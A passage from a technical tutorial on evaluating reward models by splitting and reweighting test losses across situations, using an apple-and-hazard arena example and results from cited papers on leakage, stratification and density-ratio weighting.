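In the arena with the cliff edge, the agent trained with ReQueST ate about two of the three apples on average. An agent taking random actions ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. A standard reinforcement-learning agent, trained on the true rewards, learned to eat all three, but only after falling more than 900 times. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer accidents during training, all of them mistakes by contractors recording the exploratory runs. Only ReQueST could do the task with the red blocks. The standard agent mostly tampered with the blocks.

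Rahtz and colleagues also trained a version with simpler labels, which marked a moment as good only when the agent ate an apple. That agent ate barely one apple per episode, which they attributed to how rarely apples were eaten in the first round of clips. A sketch also gives rising values to frames where the agent approaches an apple, so the contractor's sketches could teach the model about apples even in clips where the agent never ate one.

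## How is a test loss split and weighted by situation?

The split that Rahtz and colleagues describe guarantees every situation a place in the test set, but it doesn't settle how much each situation counts in the final number. A complete procedure fixes both:

1. Choose the groups, write a rule that puts each example in exactly one of them, and give each group a weight $w_g$ so that the weights add up to one. Do this before looking at any model's results.
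2. Divide the data into training and test sets so that every group has examples in both.
3. Train the reward model, then average its test losses within each group to get $L_g$.
4. Report each $L_g$ with its number of examples, along with the reweighted test loss $L_w = \sum_g w_g L_g$.

The calculation takes a few lines of Python:

```python
def reweighted_loss(losses, groups, weights):
    total = 0.0
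    for g, w in weights.items():
        in_g = [loss for loss, h in zip(losses, groups) if h == g]
        if not in_g:
            raise ValueError(f"no test examples in group {g}")
        total += w * sum(in_g) / len(in_g)
    return total
```

Raising an error for an empty group is important because skipping the group would in effect give it a loss of zero, the best possible score.

A developer who picks groups after seeing the results can unintentionally pick ones that favour a particular model. Searching the test set for groups with high losses can also mislead, because among enough candidate groups, some will have high losses by chance. A group found this way needs to be confirmed on fresh examples.

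### From group weights to example weights

Each of the $n_g$ examples in group $g$ contributes $1/n_g$ of that group's average, so its weight in $L_w$ is $w_g/n_g$. In the naive test loss, every example has weight $1/n$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{w_g/n_g}{1/n} = \frac{w_g}{n_g/n} = \frac{w_g}{p_g}.$$

Statisticians call this an importance weight. With equal group weights, the arena test set from earlier has these values:

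| Situation | Frames | $w_g$ | Weight of one frame | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neither | 920 | 1/3 | 0.00036 | 0.36 |
| Near a hazard | 50 | 1/3 | 0.0067 | 6.7 |
| Near an apple | 30 | 1/3 | 0.011 | 11.1 |

One frame near an apple now counts as much as 31 empty frames. If every $w_g$ equals $p_g$, the importance weights are all 1 and $L_w$ is the naive test loss. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), which estimates language models' benchmark scores from a small number of examples, uses the same algebra to rewrite an average of group averages as a weighted average over examples.

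A developer can also resample the test set by repeatedly picking group $g$ with probability $w_g$ and drawing a random test example from it. The unweighted average of the resulting losses equals the weighted loss $\sum_g w_g L_g$ in expectation, but the random draws add noise, so applying the weights directly is usually better.

### A stratified split leaves the average unchanged

Stratified splitting and reweighting are easy to confuse because both use groups. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) defines stratification as keeping the original class proportions in each part of the data. In its example of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species, a random test set of 50 might contain 12, 22 and 16 flowers of the three species. A stratified test set would contain 16 or 17 of each, but only because the full dataset has equal numbers of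 each species.

In the arena, a stratified test set keeps the natural shares, so the empty frames still dominate a plain average. Changing the weights changes the ranking:

| Weights (neither, hazard, apple) | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 (natural shares) | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.153 | 0.047 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 (the 2022 training batches) | 0.163 | 0.047 |

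To derive the 11% threshold mentioned earlier, give the two rare groups a total weight of $s$ and keep them in their natural ratio of 5 to 3. Their combined losses are

$$\text{A: } \frac{5 \times 0.20 + 3 \times 0.25}{8} = 0.21875, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{5 \times 0.06 + 3 \times 0.05}{8} = 0.05625.$$

A is better by 0.02 on the empty frames, which have weight $1-s$, and B is better by 0.1625 on the rare ones. B has the lower reweighted loss when

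$$0.1625\,s > 0.02\,(1-s), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s > \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.1625} \approx 0.11.$$

A developer who gives hazards and apples 30% of the weight and one who gives them 70% would both choose B. B is the better choice whenever that weight is above a threshold, which equals the other model's advantage on the common cases divided by the sum of that advantage and B's advantage on hazards and apples. Developers can therefore calculate the threshold before arguing about exact weights.

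### Keeping clips whole

Splitting single frames instead of clips puts near-copies of test frames in the training set. If a random tenth of the frames goes to the test set, both neighbours of a test frame in the middle of a clip will also be in the test set about 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). In the other 99% of cases, the network has trained on at least one of them. A network that has memorised its training frames can therefore do well on the test and still fail on new clips.

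This is a form of data leakage, a common error in which information about the test examples reaches the model during training. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collects reports of errors in 329 papers from 17 scientific fields and finds leakage in every field. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) reports that the test set is not independent of the training set in 41 of the 128 datasets in a standard time series archive. In one of them, 37% of the test series are exact copies of training series. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-centre hardware images, calculates that a random split would have left 75% of its test images with a near-duplicate in training. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* (2020) describes the case closest to the arena. Frames from the same video were in both the training and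 validation sets, so the validation score no longer indicated how the model would do on an independent test set.

Reweighting doesn't remove leakage. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) makes this point about balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each class. For a reward model, reweighting could make the effect of leakage worse. If training batches repeat the few frames near apples hundreds of times, the network is most likely to memorise those frames, and near-copies of them in the test set will have misleadingly low losses. Equal group weights then multiply the influence of those losses by 11.

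The remedy is to put each clip entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, and to balance the situations across the two sets as well as that rule allows. Baygin and colleagues put the two aims in this order because even a perfectly balanced test set is invalid if related records appear in both sets. scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* automates this, with situations as its "classes" and clips as its "groups". It matches the share of each situation as closely as it can while keeping clips whole, but a close match may be impossible if a few clips contain most of the frames.

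A developer can also group the clips by hand, according to the rarest thing each one shows (an apple being eaten, then an apple nearby, then a hazard, then none of these), and put a random fifth of each group in the test set. If ten clips show an apple being eaten, two go to the test set. This guarantees that the test set shows an apple being eaten, which grouping single frames by their ratings does not.

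Whole clips may still be too small a unit to hold out. Baygin and colleagues advise first deciding what will be new when the model is in use. If a robot will work in unfamiliar kitchens, the developer should hold out whole kitchens, because two clips from one kitchen share furniture and lighting.

Rahtz and colleagues pooled single time steps before splitting the data, and they don't mention keeping steps from the same clip together. If they split clips between the training and test sets, their test loss was probably too low, which could have contributed to the weak correlation they report between test loss and the agent's performance. The paper gives no figures from which to estimate the size of the effect.

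### When the test set has extra rare cases

Developers sometimes include rare cases in a test set more often than they occur naturally, because 30 frames are too few to measure a group's loss well. Weights can then recover the natural average. Suppose a pool contains 500 frames near a hazard, 300 near an apple and 9,200 near neither, and a developer pays for ratings of 200 random frames from each group. If model A's group losses are the same as before, its plain average over the 600 rated frames is 0.153. Weighting the groups by their shares of the pool gives 0.0267 again.

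Survey researchers use a more general version of this correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) applies it to testing image classifiers. The estimator divides each chosen example's loss by the probability of choosing it, adds up the results, and divides the total by the size of the pool. In the arena, the developer chooses an empty frame with probability 200/9,200, so each rated empty frame stands for 46 frames in the pool. Each rated hazard frame stands for 2.5 frames and each rated apple frame for 1.5.

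Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, weighted groups this way for Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The researchers put each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds in the test set so they could measure accuracy on the rare combinations more accurately. They calculated average accuracy by weighting the four combinations of bird type and background by their training shares. A conventionally trained network scored 97.3% on this average but 60.0% on its worst group.

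Later papers on Waterbirds don't all define "average accuracy" the same way. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data. *DRoP* (2024), which studies discarding training data, reports that this average falls rapidly when little of the data remains. It then plots the same results as the plain proportion of test images classified correctly.

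Recovering the natural average also requires the chosen frames to be typical of their group. In the apple-collection study, an optimiser found the second round of clips by searching for extreme predicted rewards. Group weights could correct for the number of hazard frames from that round, but not for how unusual those frames were. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator doesn't apply either, because the probability of choosing each frame is unknown. A developer can instead record which round each clip came from and calculate the natural average from the random clips alone.

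### Weighting pairs of answers

A pairwise loss depends on two answers, so groups must be based on a property of the prompt or of the pair. The prompt's subject is usually easy to record. Grouping by pair takes more work, but it can separate pairs whose rejected answer has one subtle factual error from pairs whose rejected answer is obvious nonsense, even when the prompt is the same.

*RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, weights at two levels. Within most sections, subsets with more prompts count for more. The overall score then weights four sections at 2/9 each and a fifth, made of older datasets, at 1/9. One model scored 98.3 on chat, 65.8 on difficult chat, 89.7 on safety, 94.7 on reasoning and 74.6 on the older datasets. Its overall score was 85.7, but would have been 84.6 with equal section weights.

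RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) scores five of its six categories by how often the model picks the one correct answer out of four. In the sixth, Ties, the score also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. The average of the six therefore mixes two kinds of score. A reweighted loss avoids this if every group uses the same loss function.

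A prompt with many ranked answers can also dominate its group, because ten answers produce 45 pairs while two produce only one. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, average the loss over each prompt's pairs, then give every prompt equal weight. Their main test set has 22,561 pairs and shares no prompts with the training data. A developer can combine this method with group weights by averaging the loss over pairs within each prompt, then over prompts within each group, and then applying $w_g$ to the group averages.

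Leakage between pairs can distort results in either direction. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects errors in an earlier version of the paper. The study trained small classifiers on a language model's internal states to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. For one classifier, each pair supplied two rows of data, one the exact negative of the other, and the original split put many of these rows on opposite sides. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5% after Kirin kept each pair together and changed how the software shortened long conversations.

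A second classifier judged replies one at a time, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training set. It was right only 21.75% of the time, far worse than guessing. Kirin attributes this to the classifier recognising the conversation and giving the test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong. Keeping both replies in each pair on the same side of the split raised its accuracy to 54.9%. The original paper had taken the 21.75% score as evidence about how the language model represents preferences.

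### Where the groups come from

The simplest way to sort test examples by situation is to use metadata, such as the task a robot was attempting, the dataset a prompt came from, or a simulator's record of the distance to the nearest apple. Metadata is easy to obtain and doesn't depend on the human rating.

Rahtz and colleagues split the test loss by the rating itself, which can favour a model that exaggerates. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this effect when forecasts are judged only on extreme outcomes. In the paper's simulation, the best possible forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67, and a forecast that was always 2.5 higher had an error of 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

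The same can happen with reward sketches. Suppose the correct reward for 60 frames is 0.6, but the annotator draws 0.8 for half of them and 0.4 for the other half because distances are hard to judge. The thirty frames at 0.8 make up the whole apple group, and the thirty at 0.4 fall among the 920 frames near neither. One model predicts 0.6 for all 60 frames and another predicts 0.8, and both are perfect everywhere else. The naive test loss is 0.0024 for the model that predicts 0.6 and 0.0048 for the one that predicts 0.8. With equal group weights, the losses are 0.0138 and 0.0017, so the model that exaggerates the reward gets the lower loss. Training batches drawn from the same groups would push a network's predictions upwards for the same reason.

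Grouping by measured distance, or by a second person's independent rating, avoids the problem. Lerch and colleagues note that grouping by the forecast instead of the outcome also avoids it, but two reward models would then have different groups. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) instead changes the loss function so that it emphasises extremes without rewarding exaggeration.

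When there is no metadata, a classifier can assign the groups. Rahtz and colleagues suggest training classifiers to recognise situations in real-world recordings, to check that every situation is covered. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier's probabilities as soft group labels. For example, if a frame has a 70% chance of being near an apple and a 30% chance of being near neither, its importance weight under equal group weights is 0.7 × 11.1 + 0.3 × 0.36 ≈ 7.9.

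Maxson and colleagues tested whether this weighting makes an overall score reflect small subgroups as well as large ones. Across one collection of datasets, ordinary balanced accuracy correlated at 0.95 with performance on the largest subgroup of the rare class and at 0.19 with performance on the smallest. The correlations were 0.79 and 0.44 with predicted weights, and 0.71 and 0.59 with true subgroup labels. The increase for the smallest subgroup is encouraging, but none of its correlations was statistically significant.

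Both methods require someone to name the groups first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for groups that existing labels miss. Experts can label finer categories in the test set, reviewers can look for patterns in the model's errors, or an algorithm can cluster the examples. They found performance differences of up to 20% on medically important subsets. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) clusters the internal representations of a trained network. This works only if the network represents the groups differently, so it could miss a cliff edge that the network represents in the same way as ordinary floor.

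*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) proposes judging such clusters by the performance gap between the best and worst cluster, and by purity, the extent to which examples in each cluster share the same known attribute. Because purity relies on known attributes, it can't confirm a cluster whose common feature nobody recorded.

Each $L_g$ is a plain average, so it can hide a high loss on a subgroup that nobody has defined. Maxson and colleagues give the example of a rare class in which a model detects 95% of one subgroup and 10% of another. If the second subgroup makes up a tenth of the class, the model detects 86.5% of the class overall. Giving the subgroups equal weight lowers the figure to 52.5%. In the arena, model B's loss of 0.05 near apples could come from 27 frames with a loss of 0.01 and three frames, all showing an apple behind a gate, with a loss of 0.41.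 Changing the weight of the apple group would not reveal this, because the three frames would still make up a tenth of the group.

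## Which weights should the test set use?

The right weights depend on what the developer wants to know. For the two invented reward models, six reasonable questions lead to six pairs of losses:

| What the developer wants to know | Weights (neither, hazard, apple) | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error over the collected data | Natural shares: 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
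| Average error once the robot is in use | Expected shares in use: 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.101 | 0.039 |
| Average error on what the robot meets at this point in training | Current policy's shares: 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.035 |
| Whether the model copes with every listed situation | Equal: 1/3 each | 0.153 | 0.047 |
| Expected harm from errors | Shares in use times harm: 0.27, 0.45, 0.27 | 0.162 | 0.049 |
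| How bad the model is at its worst | All weight on the worst group | 0.250 | 0.060 |

The shares in use and under the current policy are made up, as are the harms per unit of loss, which are 10 near a hazard, 2 near an apple and 1 elsewhere. A comes out ahead only with the natural shares.

### Shares in the data and shares in use

Weighting the test set by natural shares is right when the question is about the data themselves, such as the average rating in an archive. It is misleading when the developer's collection methods produced those shares, as in the apple-collection study, where an optimiser added clips with extreme predicted rewards.

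Weighting by expected shares in use avoids this, but someone has to forecast those shares, and they differ between users. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) concludes that no distribution of prompts is correct for everyone, because the right one depends on each user's application. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures the disagreement on LMArena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. For the five most disputed pairs of models, the chance that two groups of prompts favoured different models was 42% to 47%. The split was mostly between English and other languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better on non-English prompts than Opus 4 Thinking, the stronger model overall. A company with mainly Polish customers could choose the wrong model if it relied on the pooled average.

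The share of each kind of case in use also depends on the reward model being tested. Model A underrates the danger of cliff edges, so a robot trained on A would probably spend more time near them than a robot trained on B. Logs from an earlier robot therefore give only a first estimate of these shares.

### Equal weights are not neutral

Equal weights still involve a choice, because they depend on how finely someone has divided the data. With three groups, the empty frames have a third of the weight. If the developer splits them into frames that show a wall and frames that show open floor, each of the four groups gets a quarter, and the empty frames together get half. This doubles their weight relative to hazards, although the frames and the models haven't changed. Splitting the empty frames into 18 groups by wall colour would give them 90% of the weight and put model A ahead again, at 0.0315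 against 0.0325.

A benchmark in effect counts one ability twice when two of its tests measure nearly the same thing. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of language models built from six tests. Scores on two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlate at 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro moved the top model down to fourth place.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes that similar tasks should share weight. The designer chooses a measure of distance between tasks, and a formula gives each task less weight if others are close to it. Adding a near-copy of a task then changes only the weights of nearby tasks. In the arena, hazards and apples would keep roughly their old weight after the split by wall colour, as long as the distance measure put the wall colours close together. But to choose that measure, the designer still has to decide whether a cliff edge is more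 like a red block or an apple.

### Harm and the worst group

To weight by harm, a developer multiplies each situation's share in use by the harm of one unit of loss there, then divides each product by their sum. In the table, the products are 0.60 × 1, 0.10 × 10 and 0.30 × 2, which add up to 2.2, so hazards get 1.0/2.2 ≈ 0.45 of the weight.

The harm figures are usually guesses, and people on the same project can reach different ones. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors that avoiding hazards was more important than eating apples, but gave apples the largest share of each training batch. The choices are consistent, because the instructions were about the agent's behaviour and the batches were about the network's errors. But a developer choosing test weights would have put hazards first by following the instructions and apples first by following the batches.

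Group weights also multiply every squared error in a group by the same factor, whether the model overestimates or underestimates the reward. Suppose the correct reward for a frame near a hazard is −0.5. Predictions of −0.1 and −0.9 have the same squared error, but only −0.1 makes the hazard more attractive to the robot than it should be. To distinguish them, the developer would need a loss function that penalises overestimates more than underestimates.

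A developer who can't settle on harm figures may report only the highest group loss. This is also the highest value that the reweighted test loss can take:

$$\max_w \sum_g w_g L_g = \max_g L_g,$$

because moving weight towards the group with the highest loss can only raise the sum. If the group losses are accurate, the worst-group loss is therefore an upper limit on the average loss in use, whatever the shares turn out to be.

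However, worst-group loss measures only one group. Model B's loss on empty frames could rise from 0.03 to 0.05 without changing its worst-group loss of 0.06, even though empty frames are most of what the robot sees. If raters disagree strongly about one situation, that situation may stay the worst group no matter how much the model improves on the others.

The worst group can also differ between models. In the arena, it is the apple group for A and the hazard group for B. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which tests how often a classifier's set of candidate answers includes the right one, found the same instability in real data. When each group had its own threshold for including an answer, the group that was most often the worst was the worst in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with the 25% expected if all four groups were the worst equally often.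 The paper therefore reports how bad the worst group is, but not which group it is.

Some averages behave partly like a worst-group score. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) analyses a benchmark that averages scores from 498 tasks using a harmonic mean, which very low scores dominate. The ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, depending on the model. A developer can also aim between the average and the worst case by seeking good results under every weighting within a limited range. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* does this when choosing among chatbots. Widening the range improved results for the worst group and modestly worsened them for the best groups.

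### Weights that follow the policy

During training, the reward model scores the current policy's answers, so a developer might want to measure the test loss on those answers. Collecting new human judgements after every update would be too slow and expensive, but the developer can reweight existing judgements instead.

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that wrote the answers in the data and $\pi_t$ the current policy. For a prompt $x$ with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the weight is the density ratio, which compares how likely the two policies are to write that pair:

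$$\rho_t(x, y_1, y_2) = \frac{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

If the prompts and the judges' standards stay the same, the average of $\rho_t \times \text{loss}$ over the old pairs equals, in expectation, the average loss on new pairs from $\pi_t$.

The denominator is fixed once the data exist, but the numerator changes with every update. The earlier reward model, which scores 1% of the starting policy's answers 0.5 too high, has a naive test loss of 0.0025. With a strong penalty for drifting from the starting policy ($\beta = 0.25$), those answers make up about 7% of the optimal new policy's output, and the loss weighted by that output is 0.017. With a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), they make up 60%, and the weighted loss of the same reward model is 0.15.

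This weighting therefore gives most weight to the errors that training exploits and almost none to errors in the other direction. If the model had scored those answers 0.5 too low, the policy would almost never write them at $\beta = 0.1$, and the weighted loss would be about 0.00002. The loss would be that low even if those were the best answers available.

A second difficulty is that each reward model leads to its own policy, so two models would be tested with different weights. *Beyond IPS* (2026) addresses a similar problem in advertising systems, where there are several candidate policies. It trains one reward model with weights aimed at a mixture of all the candidates, in equal parts unless there is a reason to favour one. Testing two reward models on a mixture of their policies and the starting policy would make their losses comparable and keep some weight on answers that one of the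 policies no longer gives.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use density ratios to retrain the reward model. They pause policy training after every 100,000 samples to recompute the ratios and refit the reward model to the original comparisons. They use a larger reward model in place of human judges. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter language model, summaries from the standard method beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, compared with 73.6% with two rounds of retraining.

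The density ratios may not account for most of the improvement. After each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues also penalized drift from the policy's most recent version instead of from the original. In a separate set of single runs, the standard method won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing only the drift penalty raised this to 67.5%. Adding one round of retraining gave 68.6%, and two rounds gave 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the ratios heavily, because raw ratios vary so much that a few pairs can dominate the loss. The main language experiments raised each ratio to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more likely got only 1.4% more weight. The results are encouraging for retraining, but the experiments hardly tested the exact density ratio, and they didn't test whether a policy-weighted test loss predicts the outcome of training.

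Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study the weighting mathematically, in a simplified setting where the reward depends on one hidden direction in the data. Because the optimal policy's probabilities depend exponentially on the reward, evaluating a reward model at the level of the policy becomes a prediction problem with exponential weights. If $r^*$ is the true reward, $r$ the human's rating and $\hat r$ the model's score, the quantity to minimise is

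$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r^*(y)/\beta}\,\big(r - \hat r(y)\big)^2\right].$$

A small unweighted error does not guarantee a good policy, because the exponential can magnify mild errors among highly rewarded answers.

Because $r^*$ is unknown, Higuchi and colleagues analyse two substitutes. The first uses the human rating in the exponent. This gives extra weight to ratings that happen to be too high, which shifts the fitted reward upwards. In their setting, the noise has the same distribution for every answer, so the shift is also the same and doesn't affect the policy. The shift would matter if some answers were harder to rate than others. With $\beta = 0.1$, noise spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2 raises the best prediction by 0.11, but noise between −0.05 and 0.05 raises it by only 0.01, so the policy would favour answers that are hard to judge. The second substitute uses an earlier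 reward model's score in the exponent. This can concentrate the weight on a narrow set of answers that the earlier model scored highly, and it adds a factor to the paper's bounds on the policy's shortfall.

Both approaches with density ratios need the probability that $\pi_0$ assigns to each answer, which the developer may not have. A simpler approximation for groups is to run the current policy, record how often each situation occurs, and use those shares as $w_g$. This assumes that the frames encountered in each group during the run resemble the test frames in that group.

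### When training and test weights differ

A developer also has to decide whether the test weights should match the training weights. Weighting multiplies each example's loss by $w_g/p_g$. If a frame $x$ doesn't reveal which situation it shows, it belongs to group $g$ with probability $P(g \mid x)$, and the expected weighted squared error of a prediction $f$ for that frame is

$$\sum_g \frac{w_g}{p_g}\,P(g \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r - f)^2 \mid x, g\big].$$

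Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives the best prediction:

$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_g \frac{w_g}{p_g}\,P(g \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid x, g]}{\sum_g \frac{w_g}{p_g}\,P(g \mid x)}.$$

For a clear frame, one of the probabilities is 1 and the others are 0, so the weights cancel. The weights change the best prediction only when the frame is ambiguous.

Suppose a blurry frame is near an apple with probability 0.1, in which case its value is 0.8, and is otherwise near nothing, with a value of 0.2. Under natural shares, the best prediction is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. With weights of 0.4 for apples and 0.3 for empty frames, whose natural shares are 0.03 and 0.92, it is

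$$\frac{\frac{0.4}{0.03} \times 0.1 \times 0.8 + \frac{0.3}{0.92} \times 0.9 \times 0.2}{\frac{0.4}{0.03} \times 0.1 + \frac{0.3}{0.92} \times 0.9} \approx 0.69.$$

On frames like this, a prediction of 0.26 has an average loss of 0.03 under natural shares and 0.24 under the other weights. A prediction of 0.69 has average losses of 0.22 and 0.05, respectively. Each model is as good as the data allow under its own weights but looks poor under the other model's weights.

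If blurry frames are near apples as rarely in deployment as in the data, their correct expected reward is 0.26. A robot that received 0.69 for them would choose a blurry frame over a clear view worth 0.5. A test with the same weights as training would not reveal this error, because 0.69 is the best possible answer under those weights. Matching weights are still useful for detecting overfitting, since the training and test losses then differ only in their examples. To check whether balanced training has distorted the rewards, the developer should also calculate the test loss with examples weighted to match the proportions expected in deployment.

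Real networks can face trade-offs on clear examples too. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained a reward model that writes a critique before it picks the better answer. They measured its accuracy in three subjects as they added training on one subject after another:

| Training so far | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
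| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Accuracy on safety fell when Su and colleagues added mathematics and again when they added code. Accuracy on mathematics fell with each later addition. They therefore train a specialist in each subject and then use all three to teach a single model. Critiques are longer in some subjects than in others, so they multiply each subject's part of the loss by its target share divided by its observed share of the text, which is $w_g/p_g$ again.

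### When the label defines the group

The apple-collection study sorted frames by the contractor's sketch, so errors in the sketch also move frames between groups. If the right value for a frame is 0.65 and the sketched values scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31% of such frames will land above 0.7 and count as "close to an apple". Rahtz and colleagues report that sketched values varied from one sketch to the next, mainly because distances to apples were hard to judge.

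The frames in an extreme group are partly there by luck, so even an ideal predictor errs systematically on them. In the forecasting simulation by Lerch and colleagues, two-thirds of the variation in outcomes is unpredictable, so when the outcome is 2, the best possible forecast averages 0.67. Similarly, an ideal reward model would tend to score the apple group below its sketches. This shortfall is not evidence of a fault, and a model without it may be making predictions that are too extreme.

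The formula for the best prediction shows how far training on these groups can shift a network's predictions. In the earlier example, frames whose correct value is 0.6 receive 0.8 half the time and 0.4 the other half. With weights of 0.4 for the apple group and 0.3 for the empty frames, the best prediction is 0.79, which is above the 0.7 threshold at which the agent in the study could begin to earn its bonus for eating an apple.

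Balancing "Yes" and "No" labels also defines groups by the label, but it does less damage when the reward is a difference of log probabilities. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, train a model to judge whether an answer satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity. The reward is $\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$. Reweighting the labels multiplies the odds of "Yes" by the same factor for every answer:

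$$\frac{P_w(\text{Yes} \mid x)}{P_w(\text{No} \mid x)} = \frac{w_{\text{Yes}}/p_{\text{Yes}}}{w_{\text{No}}/p_{\text{No}}} \times \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid x)}{P(\text{No} \mid x)}.$$

In their data, 64.6% of the labels were "Yes". Balancing the two labels lowers every reward by about 0.60 and leaves the order of the answers unchanged, at least for an ideal model.

Wang and colleagues balanced the labels within each principle by randomly discarding examples of the more common one. The score on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, fell from 83.6 to 81.5, with the largest drop in chat, from 85.3 to 80.4. The score on JudgeBench, another benchmark, stayed at 76.3. They conclude that the original imbalance did no substantial harm, which fits the calculation above. However, balancing also removed slightly more than half of the training data, and they would have needed to train a model on a random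 half to separate the two effects. The experiment also concerns training weights, so it gives no reason to leave a test set unbalanced.

### Can the weights flatter a model?

One risk of reweighting is that whoever chooses the weights can make a favoured model win. *BenchScope* drew 10,000 random sets of weights for its six tests. The top model changed 12% of the time when the weights stayed close to equal, 19% when they varied moderately and 63% when they varied widely. Weights can also favour a model without any intent to mislead. Wang and colleagues traced one model's published RM-Bench score of 86.4 to an average over samples. The benchmark's own rule, an average over four subjects, gives 83.1.

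The procedure described earlier answers the objection better than going back to the naive average. Publishing every group loss lets readers apply their own weights, and fixing the groups and weights in advance keeps the results from influencing them. The groups need to be fixed too, because someone who wanted model A to win could keep equal weights and split the empty frames by wall colour. The naive average doesn't answer the objection because it weights groups by their natural shares, which whoever collected the data influenced.

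Developers can also show the range of weights over which a ranking holds. In Su and colleagues' results, the model trained only on mathematics beats the base model by 85.6% to 81.8% if mathematics, code and safety count equally. The base model wins only when safety has more than 71% of the total weight, with the rest split equally between mathematics and code. A reader who cares mainly about safety might well accept that weighting.

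*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* covers the whole range by drawing weights at random. With three groups, the calculation is simple enough to do exactly. Model A has the lower loss when

$$0.02\,w_{\text{neither}} > 0.14\,w_{\text{hazard}} + 0.20\,w_{\text{apple}},$$

which holds for about 1% of all possible weightings. That figure is not the probability that A is the better model, because some weightings are far more plausible than others. The natural shares are among the 1%.

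## How much precision does reweighting cost?

With equal weights, the 30 frames near apples carry a third of the total weight in the arena's test loss. A different sample of 30 frames could easily have given a different average loss. Reweighting therefore usually makes a test loss less precise, and a developer can calculate by how much.

Let $s_g$ be the standard deviation of the losses on single examples in group $g$. If the examples are independent, the average of $n_g$ of them has variance $s_g^2/n_g$. Multiplying that average by $w_g$ multiplies its variance by $w_g^2$, so

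$$\text{Var}(L_w) = \sum_g \frac{w_g^2\, s_g^2}{n_g}.$$

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical gap between the measured loss and the loss on an unlimited supply of similar examples.

With natural shares, $w_g = n_g/n$, so a group with few examples also has a tiny squared weight, and its term is only $p_g s_g^2/n$. Other weights remove this protection. Suppose that for both reward models, the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 on empty frames and 0.3 near hazards and apples. The variance, in millionths, is then:

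| Situation | Frames | Natural shares | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near neither | 920 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Near a hazard | 50 | 4.5 | 200 |
| Near an apple | 30 | 2.7 | 333 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9.5 | 534 |
| Standard error | | 0.003 | 0.023 |

Reweighting raises the standard error more than sevenfold. The apple frames account for 62% of the new variance, and the 920 empty frames account for less than 0.1%.

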